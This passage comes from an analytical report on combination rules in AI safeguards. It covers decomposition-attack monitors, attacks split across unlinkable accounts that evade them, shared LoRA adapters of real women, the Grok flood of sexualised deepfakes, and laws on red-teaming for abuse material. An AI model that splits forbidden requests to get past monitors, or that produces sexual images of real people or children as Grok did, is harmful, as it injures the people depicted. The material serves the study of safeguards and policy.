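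The test behind the table had ten harmless conversations for every harmful one. With 100 for every harmful one, recall fell to 65.8% at a false positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for the ordinary monitor at the same rate. Real services have a larger share of harmless traffic, so the advantage may shrink further. An attack made up of many requests counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of them, while the false positive rate applied to single conversations. If errors were independent, a rate of 1.47% would give someone who had 100 harmless conversations a 77% chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

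Brown and colleagues gave six people full access to how the monitor worked, had them try to defeat it for two months, and improved it in response. They conclude that the monitor helps, but that someone who disguises the parts well enough can still avoid detection.

TwinGate uses a small model trained to turn each request into a list of numbers, such that parts of the same harmful task get similar lists. If $z_t$ is the list for the current request, the system blocks the request when

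$$\max_{j<t} \; z_t \cdot z_j > \tau,$$

where $z_j$ is the list for an earlier request and $\tau$ is a threshold. One sufficiently similar earlier request from anyone is enough. To limit false alarms, a second model first checks whether the request nearly repeats an earlier one, in which case TwinGate applies the earlier decision again. In one test, the first block came on average at request 2.65, so the user typically had one or two answers already. That would be too late for a combination with only two parts.

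### When a provider cannot link the requests

Four months later, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a team with the same lead author, published much less encouraging results in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They studied users who submit the parts through accounts that the provider cannot connect. They proved that the provider's records can be identical whether one person receives all the answers and combines them or the answers go to unrelated people who never meet. Any monitor that relies on those records must treat both situations the same way, however well it interprets the requests.

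They also worked out what protection costs. Suppose an attacker needs several parts and gets one attempt at each, and the monitor cannot distinguish the attacker's requests from innocent requests for the same parts. Let $d$ be the number of innocent requests for the least popular part, and let $B$ be the average number of innocent requests that the provider is willing to block. The lowest achievable chance of a successful attack is then

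$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{d}\right).$$

In the treasure hunt, suppose 50 honest players ask about the door, 40 about the corner and 20 about the roof. To be certain of stopping two cheats who share clues, the organisers must refuse the least popular clue, the roof, to everyone, including the 20 honest players who want it. If they will refuse only two of those 20 on average, the cheats succeed 90% of the time.

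Banning one part of a forbidden combination blocks few innocent requests if hardly anyone wants that part for another purpose. But ordinary portraits of real people and nudes of invented people are both popular where a service permits them. To stop users from combining the two elsewhere into sexual images of real people, a service would have to refuse a very large number of innocent requests.

Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on 91 cyberattack programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of code. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. In the main test, the best policy within both limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed. TwinGate stopped no attacks within these limits. This does not contradict its earlier results, because this test used different tasks and compared attacks with innocent requests for the same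 code.

To test the problem of linking requests separately from the problem of understanding them, the researchers gave one policy a perfect list of which piece of code each request would supply. The table shows how that policy performed with different histories, and how a hypothetical monitor would perform if it knew who would combine the answers.

| History used | Attacks that succeeded | Innocent requests for the same code blocked |
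|---|---|---|
| Each account separately | 100% | 0% |
| All users together | 0% | 22.34% |
| Everyone who would share answers | 0% | 0% |

Keeping a separate history for each account failed because the attacker used a new account for each part. Combining all histories stopped the attacks, but it treated unrelated users as accomplices. A better language model would not solve either problem without information about which users share answers.

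Account history can help if innocent users have established accounts and attackers use new ones. In the most favourable arrangement tested, blocking certain requests from new accounts stopped every attack while refusing only about 0.8% of innocent requests for the same code. But when attackers could try again after a refusal, their success rate rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. The researchers chose these account patterns because public data does not show how real users share answers, so a real service could fall anywhere between the most and least favourable arrangements.

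### Other providers, long gaps and privacy

A provider can make new accounts harder to get, for example by requiring payment or proof of identity. Sun and colleagues note that such measures reduce access and privacy as well as misuse. The measures also don't stop a user from getting one part from one company and another part elsewhere. To detect that, companies would have to compare their customers' requests, and they still wouldn't see requests to models that people run on their own computers.

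A monitor can connect two requests only if the provider still has a record of the earlier one, so if the provider deletes records after 30 days, the monitor cannot link requests made six weeks apart. Keeping records longer catches more users who spread their requests out, but it also exposes more about everyone else if the records leak or a government demands them.

Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". The description fits especially well when the requests concern sex, because a history of requests for nude images could reveal a user's sexual interests. The EU's GDPR gives information about a person's sex life extra protection. TwinGate has the advantage of not tying requests to accounts, but it still stores a numerical summary of every request. One user's requests can also lead it to refuse another's.

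Account histories are still useful for investigations. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty targets by giving it small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic reconstructed the operation from separate sessions and banned the accounts. Investigators can take days and read far more context than an automatic monitor, but some of the harm may have happened by then.

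### Adapters and models as separate files

With open image models, the parts can be files instead of requests. A user might download a model trained to produce adult content and an adapter that adds a real woman's likeness. A site may permit each file, but the user can run them together on their own computer to produce sexual images of her. Neither the files' makers nor the site receives the prompt or the picture.

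Most such adapters use a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If $W$ is one of the tables of numbers that hold an image model's weights, an adapter leaves it unchanged and adds a small correction,

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are much narrower tables. For example, if $W$ has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. With $A$ and $B$ only 16 numbers wide, the correction takes 96,000 numbers, or about 1% as many. The result is a small file that people can share easily and use with other versions of the same model. Because of compositional generalisation, the adapter does not need to contain any nudity, and the adult model does not need to contain the woman's face.

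*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the models of real people available on Civitai and Hugging Face, two large sites for sharing AI models, using data up to December 2024. Civitai had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with 14,908,183 downloads in total, an average of about 430 each. Four in five of these models were LoRA adapters.

Some of these people were not famous. More than 1,000 models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 followers. Some adapters needed only about 20 photos of a person, and many private people have posted that many online.

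The researchers also examined 15,349 models from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and judged from names and descriptions that 2,081 were meant to depict real people. Of these, 1,884 were on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face, and 96.4% depicted women. The published table by gender gives totals of 2,083 models and 2,008 depicting women, but its rows add up to 2,081 and 2,006, which leaves the percentage unchanged.

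These figures count models of real people, not sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate any images, and a download doesn't show what the user made. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2% had the tag "nude". Tags probably understate the sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 14 depicted adult film performers. Some users surely made parody or fan art, though the study found no sign that the people depicted had consented.

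### What a hosting site can enforce

At the time of the study, Civitai effectively had a combination rule for the pictures on its site. It allowed adult content and models of real people, but prohibited showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context". An uploader could comply by advertising an adapter with pictures of the person clothed. Hawkins and colleagues call this a loophole, because the rule covered the pictures on display but not what people could make with the files. Hugging Face's policy was stricter, because it prohibited publishing content without the explicit consent of the people represented. The 197 models found there suggest that the company did not enforce this consistently.

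A site can do more when one file already contains the combination. If someone trains an adapter on explicit pictures of a named woman, the site can inspect the description, the sample pictures and any training images it requires, then delete the file and ban the uploader. Civitai reported blocking about 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material, and the Oxford researchers found no models there intended to produce photorealistic pictures of children. Hosts can therefore enforce a rule about single files fairly well when they try.

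Enforcement against uploaders could also be efficient. The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. About half of the accounts had uploaded only one model each, and the other half had uploaded 96% of the total. Banned users could open new accounts, but they would have to rebuild their collections and followings.

A rule against combining two files that are each permitted is much harder to enforce. In principle, a site could copy the Chinese Wall model and refuse adult models to any account that had downloaded a real person's likeness. But someone could get around this with a second account or another site, and the rule would also obstruct an artist who wanted the two files for separate projects. A site that generates images on its own servers can enforce the rule more easily because it has both files, the prompt and the finished picture, and can check them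 together.

For downloads, a rule about the likeness alone is more practical. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites require evidence of consent before they host a model of a real person. That would protect people before anyone downloaded the file, and a site would have to check each uploaded model only once, instead of judging every image someone might make with it. Civitai went further in 2025 and banned models of real people. Neither measure removes copies that people have already downloaded, and the models that the Oxford study counted had nearly 15 million downloads by the end of 2024.

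## What do the records of sexual deepfakes show?

When someone uses a home computer to combine an image model that makes adult content with an adapter that reproduces a real woman's likeness, no company receives both parts. In the Grok episode, by contrast, xAI ran the model and had the photo, the instruction and the finished picture, and its sister company X knew which account had posted the photo. Because xAI permitted adult content and images of real people separately, the episode is probably the largest real-world test of a rule against combining the two.

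### How the flood began

xAI and X added the features needed to make sexual deepfakes with Grok over about nine months in 2025. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada under the country's privacy law for businesses, gives the chronology. In March, xAI let users of X generate pictures by addressing a public account called @Grok, and about a month later it let them edit pictures the same way. In July, it introduced an image model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable after an edit. It released its "spicy mode" for adult content the same summer, according to Jaruszewski's *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026). On 23 and 24 December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including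 pictures that other people had posted.

The button took users to Grok's website, but most of the abuse happened through the @Grok account. Someone could reply to a woman's photo with an instruction to alter it, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same public thread.

xAI and X began investigating on 28 December. That day, the @Grok account apologised for an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. It posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for the New York Times.

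X could tell whether the person asking Grok to edit a photo had also posted it, which is some evidence of consent that an ordinary image generator lacks. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person addressing Grok had not written the original post. These figures include ordinary questions as well as the requests for pictures, which made up at least a quarter of the posts. X could have refused to change anyone's clothing unless the requester had posted the photo. That check would have been imperfect, because people also post photos of their friends, but it would not have needed face recognition.

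The companies told the Canadian investigators that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. This can explain only some of the deepfakes. Bouchaud found that words about clothing and its removal were common in the requests, so many users apparently asked openly.

xAI also had a written combination rule before the flood. Its acceptable use policy prohibited depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner", and it had filters on prompts and outputs, some of which looked for particular words. But a picture of a stranger in a bikini may not count as pornographic. Some of the images therefore got past the filters, while others may never have broken the rule.

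### What xAI prohibited, and where

On 8 January 2026, X limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers. xAI told the Canadian investigators that on the same day it also stopped the account from producing sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and that it extended the block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January.

X's safety team announced the new rule on 14 January, saying it had taken measures against "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", DW reported. The measures applied to the Grok account and to all users, including those who paid. The rule was weaker for pictures generated from scratch, since Grok would refuse to show real people in revealing clothing only in places where such images were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

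Grok's editing rule applied to edits that showed a real person in revealing clothing, regardless of consent. This made the rule easier to enforce, but it also meant refusing a woman who wanted to see herself in a swimsuit. The rule covered clothing that US and EU laws on intimate images do not. However, whether a picture was forbidden now depended on how the user had made it, where the user was and which version of Grok had produced it.

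Accounts conflict on whether the block covered Grok's app and website. xAI said the block reached them on 14 January, but Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that it did not extend to them. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) also found that the app and website could produce far more explicit images than the account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. Explicit images alone do not show that the rule had failed, since xAI still allowed sexual images of invented adults, but they do show that nudity remained available to anyone who could get a real person's likeness past the filter's check for real people.

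### How many images Grok made

Three groups measured what the @Grok account posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, published the largest estimate. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as its classifier, according to Red Hot Cyber.

| | New York Times | CCDH | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | 20,000 random images | 20,000 images |
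| Period covered | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| What counted | Sexual images of women | Men, women or children in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in sexual-looking fluid | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis |
| Classifier | Two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | GPT-4.1-mini, with images of children checked by hand | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with 100 images checked by hand |
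| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | None |

CCDH's total is 1.2 million higher than the New York Times's. CCDH's longer period explains little of the gap, because 65% of 4.4 million images would still be about 2.9 million. The New York Times counted only women, which explains more. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images of people in minimal attire showed women, and 81% of 2.9 million is about 2.3 million. The remaining half a million presumably comes from differences in definitions and classifiers.

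The New York Times's method would tend to undercount sexual images of women. Conger and colleagues used one model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, and counted an image only if both models flagged it. If either model missed an image, it was left out of the count, just as a combination filter with two detectors would fail to catch it. The journalists described their estimate as conservative.

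CCDH's estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images is less precise than it looks. CCDH found 12,995 such images in its sample and scaled up, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. If the sample of 20,000 was random, chance would move the total by only about 30,000 either way. Classifier errors could move it more. Red Hot Cyber gives the classifier's F1 score as 95%, which would fit a true total from about 2.7 million, if all the errors were false alarms, to about 3.3 million, if all were misses.

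A fourth count, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, supports the general scale. She analysed 24 hours of @Grok's posts in early January and found about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times's total averages about 8,300 an hour over nine days, and CCDH's averages about 11,400 an hour over eleven days.

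None of these classifiers checked whether the people were real or had consented. The totals are therefore estimates of all sexualised images, including any pictures of invented people and jokes like Musk's picture of himself. The number of nonconsensual intimate images under any of the laws discussed earlier must be lower, perhaps much lower, because many of the pictures showed swimwear. Later accounts often omit this distinction. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-written summary, describes all three million images as nonconsensual.

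The estimates for children are even easier to misread. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and scaled that count up to an estimate of 23,338. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud reported that 2% of the AI Forensics sample, or about 400 images, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure included people in ordinary clothes and 18-year-olds, who are adults. Bouchaud examined these images by hand and found that 30 showed young women or girls in minimal attire.

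Vergnolle (2026) wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok had generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. But CCDH's definition of "sexualised" included swimwear, and whether an image is CSAM depends on each country's law. If only a tenth of the estimated images met the legal definition, Grok would still have published more than 2,000 in eleven days.

On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still view it.

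Most of the people in the pictures were not famous. Only 6% of the images in the AI Forensics sample showed a public figure that Gemini recognised, and the most common of these were men such as Donald Trump and Cristiano Ronaldo, who were probably not the usual targets of sexual edits. A filter based on a list of celebrities' names would therefore have missed most of the abuse, as it would have in the 4chan collection that Cui and colleagues studied.

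### Did the restrictions work?

By 13 and 14 January, the share of @Grok's images that showed people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics. The mix of requests almost certainly changed over this period, because X had limited the feature to paying subscribers on 8 January and people tend to stop asking for something once they learn it fails. If the mix had stayed the same, a drop from 53% to 10% would mean that the restrictions stopped about 90% of the requests for such pictures. The drop came before or around the public announcement, so it was due to the earlier measures, the bad publicity or both.

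Conger and colleagues reported that, where xAI's rule applied, Grok now largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The rule covered "revealing clothing" and gave bikinis only as an example, so the filter seems to have blocked bikinis more reliably than other revealing clothing.

In the closest thing to a direct test, Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and colleagues to the Grok chatbot, whose answers are private, and asked for sexualised versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The reporters chose the requests, so these rates don't describe ordinary use, but they suggest the chatbot was still far less restricted than Grok's public account.

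Reuters found that Grok complied even when users explicitly said that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A filter normally cannot detect a lack of consent, but these requests combined a photo of a real person and an instruction to sexualise it with the reporters' statement that the person objected. Grok still often made the picture. Those failures came from weak safeguards, since the requests contained all the information needed to refuse them.

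In March, X Corp., which runs X, told the Canadian investigators that its actions had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The investigators replied that it was unclear what total had been halved. The number of remaining violations would be modest if that total was a few thousand, but still enormous if it was the number from January.

In June, WIRED found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US elected official on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some were photorealistic, and some showed full nudity or simulated sexual acts. IBTimes UK reported that xAI removed the links WIRED had found.

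Hutchinson (2026), in *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*, took this as evidence that users could still make such pictures. WIRED's own headline was that Grok was still "hosting" them, but a picture on the site in June could date from before the January restrictions. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly, so new pictures were probably appearing too. At a minimum, xAI had failed to find old ones, even though famous women should have been the easiest to protect.

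### Who answers for the images

xAI and X argued in Canada that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. In July, xAI acted on this view and sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Such a suit may deter some people. It can't do much about a flood in which, going by AI Forensics' sample, thousands of users each made a few pictures: 8,500 people had requested its 20,000 images. Abuse was more concentrated among the worst offenders, however. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British research organisation, found that prolific posters had produced a substantial share of it, according to CIR's *Grok’d*, so action against a limited number of accounts could still help.

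Victims have sued xAI. One woman, now 18, learned from an investigator that her classmate's adult brother had allegedly used Grok to turn an ordinary group photo from her school graduation, taken when she was 14, into sexual material. Spider's Web's *Musk ma poważny problem. Grok przerabiał zdjęcia, posypały się pozwy* (2026), which drew on reporting by Bloomberg, said she had joined a suit against the company. According to the suit, nobody can establish how many people now have the altered version. Vergnolle reported that plaintiffs also claim xAI failed to use industry-standard safeguards. The courts have not yet ruled on these allegations. SpaceX, xAI's parent company since February, estimated Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing, according to Clubic.

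In June, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada became the first of the main investigators to reach a conclusion. It found that both companies had broken the law by using people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent. Because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially, the Office rejected the argument that only users were responsible. It accepted that checking the consent of everyone depicted might be impractical on a service like X, but held that this did not reduce the companies' duties. If they could not verify consent, they needed safeguards that effectively prevented the images.

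The office also criticised the risk assessments the companies had made beforehand. xAI had considered that individual "bad actors" might misuse Grok, and had relied partly on limiting how much people could do without logging in. It had not considered that many ordinary, logged-in users might do the same thing at once. It had also made no separate assessment of the @Grok account, reasoning that it only gave users another way to reach existing features. The office disagreed, because @Grok published its pictures to everyone in the thread.

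The office recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to annual independent audits and regular monitoring. They also described new measures, including a system under development that would take the context of a request into account. The office considered the matter unresolved because the companies had not shown that any of these steps worked. It cannot impose fines, and the commissioner used the case to call for the power to issue penalties and binding orders.

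In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. By October, it was deciding whether X had broken its duties. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom had found that some users who had not verified their age could reach pornography on X, but it narrowed the investigation to illegal content and complaint handling after X changed its systems. The UK's data protection regulator is also investigating.

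The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. According to Vergnolle, the investigation was still open on 3 December. Vergnolle also found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* explains that Ireland's data protection regulator is separately investigating whether X processed personal data lawfully and built in adequate safeguards.

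### Reports, images, victims and prevalence

Statistics on sexual deepfakes count different things. If a boy makes 30 fake nudes of three classmates and posts them on two websites, a count of images would include 30 and a count of victims would include three. The websites might file two reports or none, and an incident database might add one entry if a newspaper covers the case. A survey would count the three victims only if they knew about the pictures.

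Incident databases are the least suited to measuring scale. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that groups news reports by event, would count either a single fake nude or a mass release of millions as one incident. The OECD's database has the same problem and can also count an event more than once, with separate entries for the mass creation of deepfakes with Grok and for Canada's findings about it. The second entry, OECD's *Canadian Watchdog Finds X's Grok AI Tool Violated Privacy Laws* (2026), states that the commissioner found that Grok had enabled users to create millions of nonconsensual deepfakes, but the commissioner's office declined to take a position on the number. These databases are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, but a rise in entries may partly reflect greater press attention.

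Complaints cover a tiny part of all sexual deepfakes. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts as CSAM or NCII after reports from users in Canada, where it had about 8.8 million daily users. No one knows how many of the millions of Grok images showed Canadians, but the number was surely far higher than 126.

By contrast, counts of CSAM reports can overstate how much of it AI systems generate. American companies must report such material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they find it. Reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, and to more than a million in 2025. But most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it collected for training AI models, so the increase doesn't show that AI systems generated fifteen times as many images that year.

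Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse material online and has it removed, confirmed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The growth is almost certainly real, given how much video generators improved that year. The totals are minimums, because analysts can count only what they find, and they don't have access to private collections.

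Surveys are the best evidence about how many people are affected. In a 2024 study by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues, 2.2% of more than 16,000 people in ten countries said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes. Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report, and 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Young people may be victims more often, since classmates are common perpetrators, but differences in the surveys' countries, dates and wording could also contribute to the gap. In February 2026, UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had been victims in one year.

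The true figures could be higher or lower. Some victims never find out, and the woman in the suit against xAI didn't know until an investigator told her. Other people may suspect a deepfake that does not exist, or count a crude edit made without AI as a deepfake. Most of this data also predates the Grok flood, and surveys rarely establish which tool someone used.

### Which tools made the images

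People can seldom tell from a picture which tool made it. But the @Grok account posted its pictures publicly under its own name, so outsiders could collect millions of them and attribute every one to Grok. Researchers have no comparable record for services that return pictures privately or for models that people run at home, so Grok's share of all sexual deepfakes probably looks larger than it is.

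The same caution applies to comparisons with other mainstream services. CIR notes that ChatGPT and Google's image generator were "far less visibly abused at scale" and suggests that even basic safeguards can be effective. That is likely, given how much more those services block. But ChatGPT does not post its pictures to a public feed, so the same amount of abuse would also be less visible there.

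Nudification sites and apps exist to remove clothing from photos, so they have no combination rule to enforce. In 2025, the publication Indicator found that 85 such sites together averaged about 18.5 million visitors a month. A visitor may make no pictures or hundreds, so this figure measures interest better than output. In *Sexualized images on X*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, Marsh argues that the problem of AI-made sexual images on X goes well beyond Grok. X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into the problem.

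Before Grok, the best-known collections of sexual deepfakes were on specialised forums. One of the largest, Mr. Deepfakes, held 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to researchers cited by Conger and colleagues. Over the period the New York Times counted, Grok posted more than 43,000 sexualised images every six hours on average. However, the forum's videos were mostly explicit and took more work to make, while many of Grok's images showed people in swimwear.

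Open models leave the weakest records of use. The downloads that Hawkins and colleagues counted show that many people had the means to make sexual images of particular women at home, but nobody can tell how many did. Offenders also combine tools. In January 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation found sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum whose users said they had made them with Grok. An offender can start with a mainstream service and make the image more explicit with another tool, and attributing the image to either one alone is then partly wrong.

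### The missing count of blocked requests

Almost every figure above counts only the forbidden images that got through, which is not enough to work out a safeguard's recall. Suppose that 1.8 million forbidden images got through Grok's filters. The filters' recall would be 10% if they had blocked another 200,000 forbidden requests and 90% if they had blocked another 16.2 million, but the public would have seen the same number of images in both cases.

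The share of requests blocked can also overstate how well a filter protects people. If a user fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth attempt, the filter has blocked 90% of the requests, but the user still has the picture. A more useful measure for the woman in the photo is the share of people who tried to make a picture of her and eventually succeeded. A provider could estimate this by grouping attempts that involve the same upload, but none of the sources on Grok contains such a figure.

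The records also don't show how often xAI's filters refused permitted requests, such as pictures of invented swimmers, after 14 January. The drop in sexualised images that AI Forensics measured could have come from a precise combination rule or from something close to a blanket ban on revealing clothing.

xAI itself may not have the numbers. When the Canadian investigators asked how many harmful or nonconsensual deepfakes its app and website had generated, it said it had no reliable method of working that out. This is partly the consent problem again, because a company that cannot tell which pictures are nonconsensual cannot count them. It could still count sexualised edits of uploaded photos that show a lifelike person, and have people check a random sample of both the blocked and the completed requests. The annual audits that xAI and X accepted in Canada are supposed to include statistics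 on how effective the safeguards are. If the companies publish them with the number of attempts, they could provide the first real failure rate for a combination rule in a widely used product.

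## Why do providers ban one part outright, and what does that cost?

xAI let Grok draw both nudity and real people, and tried to block only the combination. Other companies ban one of the two parts, which leaves nothing to combine. OpenAI and Google keep explicit material out of their image generators. Civitai, the model-sharing site, made the opposite choice in 2025, when it kept adult content and banned all depictions of real people. Some of the reasons for such bans are on record, in company announcements or in press reports based on insiders. Others are inferences from the companies' incentives.

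### Who bears the cost of a mistake

In the earlier worked example, a blanket ban refused about 180 extra harmless requests for each extra violation it stopped. Anyone who thinks one sexual image of a real woman is worse than 180 such refusals should therefore prefer the ban.

OpenAI has publicly reasoned this way about children. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote that the company chose to "play it safe" whenever a decision involved younger users. For adults, the argument from unequal harm is mostly an inference.

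The consequences for a company are even more lopsided than the harm to other people. An art student bears most of the loss when the company refuses their request, but the company may face lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity if it lets a forbidden image through. After the Grok episode, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and India threatened to remove X's legal immunity, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* reported that the episode also worried investors in OpenAI. This is direct evidence that liability and reputation influence these decisions.

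The EU ban on systems that make nonconsensual intimate images may add to the pressure on developers to block all nudity. A developer that does so can probably show more easily that its safeguards are adequate, because it doesn't have to explain how it checks identity or consent.

### Testing for images that are illegal to make

A provider that permits adult nudity has to make sure its generator never shows a nude child. Developers normally check this by red teaming, in which testers act as hostile users and try to get forbidden output. In the US, a successful test for CSAM could itself be a crime, because it would create the material. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*, the law forbids red teaming with CSAM even if the material is simulated.

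As of September 2025, no federal law protected companies or researchers who ran such adversarial tests (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own laws, but a state exemption does not prevent a federal prosecution.

The legal position seems to have changed little since then. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn wrote in a January 2026 essay, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, that the law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, which frightens companies away from testing. In April, in *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), OpenAI asked states to protect good-faith red teaming and asked the federal government for clear protection for tests that involve images.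 The following month, the U.S. Senate passed the *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, but that bill covers companies that store abuse material for law enforcement agencies.

Britain went further in November 2025, when the government proposed a testing defence in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers would authorise particular AI developers and child-protection organisations to check whether a model can produce abuse images. Pfefferkorn has suggested a similar limit for the US, under which immunity would cover only a company's employees and contractors. Such limits address the main objection to a testing defence, that offenders could pose as safety researchers.

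Without permission to test the combination, a developer can test only its parts. Suppose an age classifier recognises 97.9% of pictures of children, as OpenAI's did for the first Sora, and a nudity detector recognises 95% of nude pictures. If both rates held for nude pictures of children, a filter that required both to flag a picture would catch between 92.9% and 95% of them. But the age classifier might do worse on these pictures if, for example, it relies partly on children's clothes, and the developer cannot lawfully create the pictures needed to check.

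A blanket ban on nudity applies regardless of age, so the developer can measure its filter on lawful pictures of adults. It still has to assume that the filter works about as well on pictures of children, but it no longer depends on an age classifier that it can't fully test. This is a good reason to ban nudity, and the testing problem is well documented. However, none of the companies discussed here has publicly given this reason, so its influence on bans is an inference.

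Researchers have found a partial way around the law. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* reports that a team from MIT and Thorn audited adapters without generating any pictures. They fed random numbers into an adapted model, recorded how the adapter changed the calculations at several points inside the model, and averaged the changes into a summary. They then compared that summary with those of adapters already known to produce CSAM, other harmful images or safe content. The test covered variants of three types of model, and the method identified every adapter specialised for CSAM.

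A hosting site could use this method to screen uploads for adapters specialised for abuse. It wouldn't solve the harder problem of combinations, because a general model that learned about children and nudity from separate pictures has no such adapter to inspect.

### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI came close to relaxing its own ban on sexual content, though for text rather than images. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults, saying that OpenAI wanted to "treat adult users like adults". The company later postponed this "adult mode" from December to the first quarter of 2026. On 25 March 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo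 para adultos* (2026) reported that in September the feature still had no launch date.

The plan resembled a combination rule. Adults could have erotic conversations and minors could use ChatGPT, but minors could not have erotic conversations. The rule depended on the user's age, so OpenAI had to estimate it from account information instead of from a picture of someone's face.

OpenAI's age-prediction system was wrong about 10% of the time in internal tests, according to The Next Web. heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* and Axios put the error rate above 10%. None of them gives separate rates for adults and minors, which matter more than the overall figure. If a service with 1,000,000 users, 50,000 of them minors, misclassified 10% of each group, it would admit 5,000 minors and turn away 95,000 adults. The adults could correct the mistake by showing an identity document,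 but the minors would have no reason to correct it.

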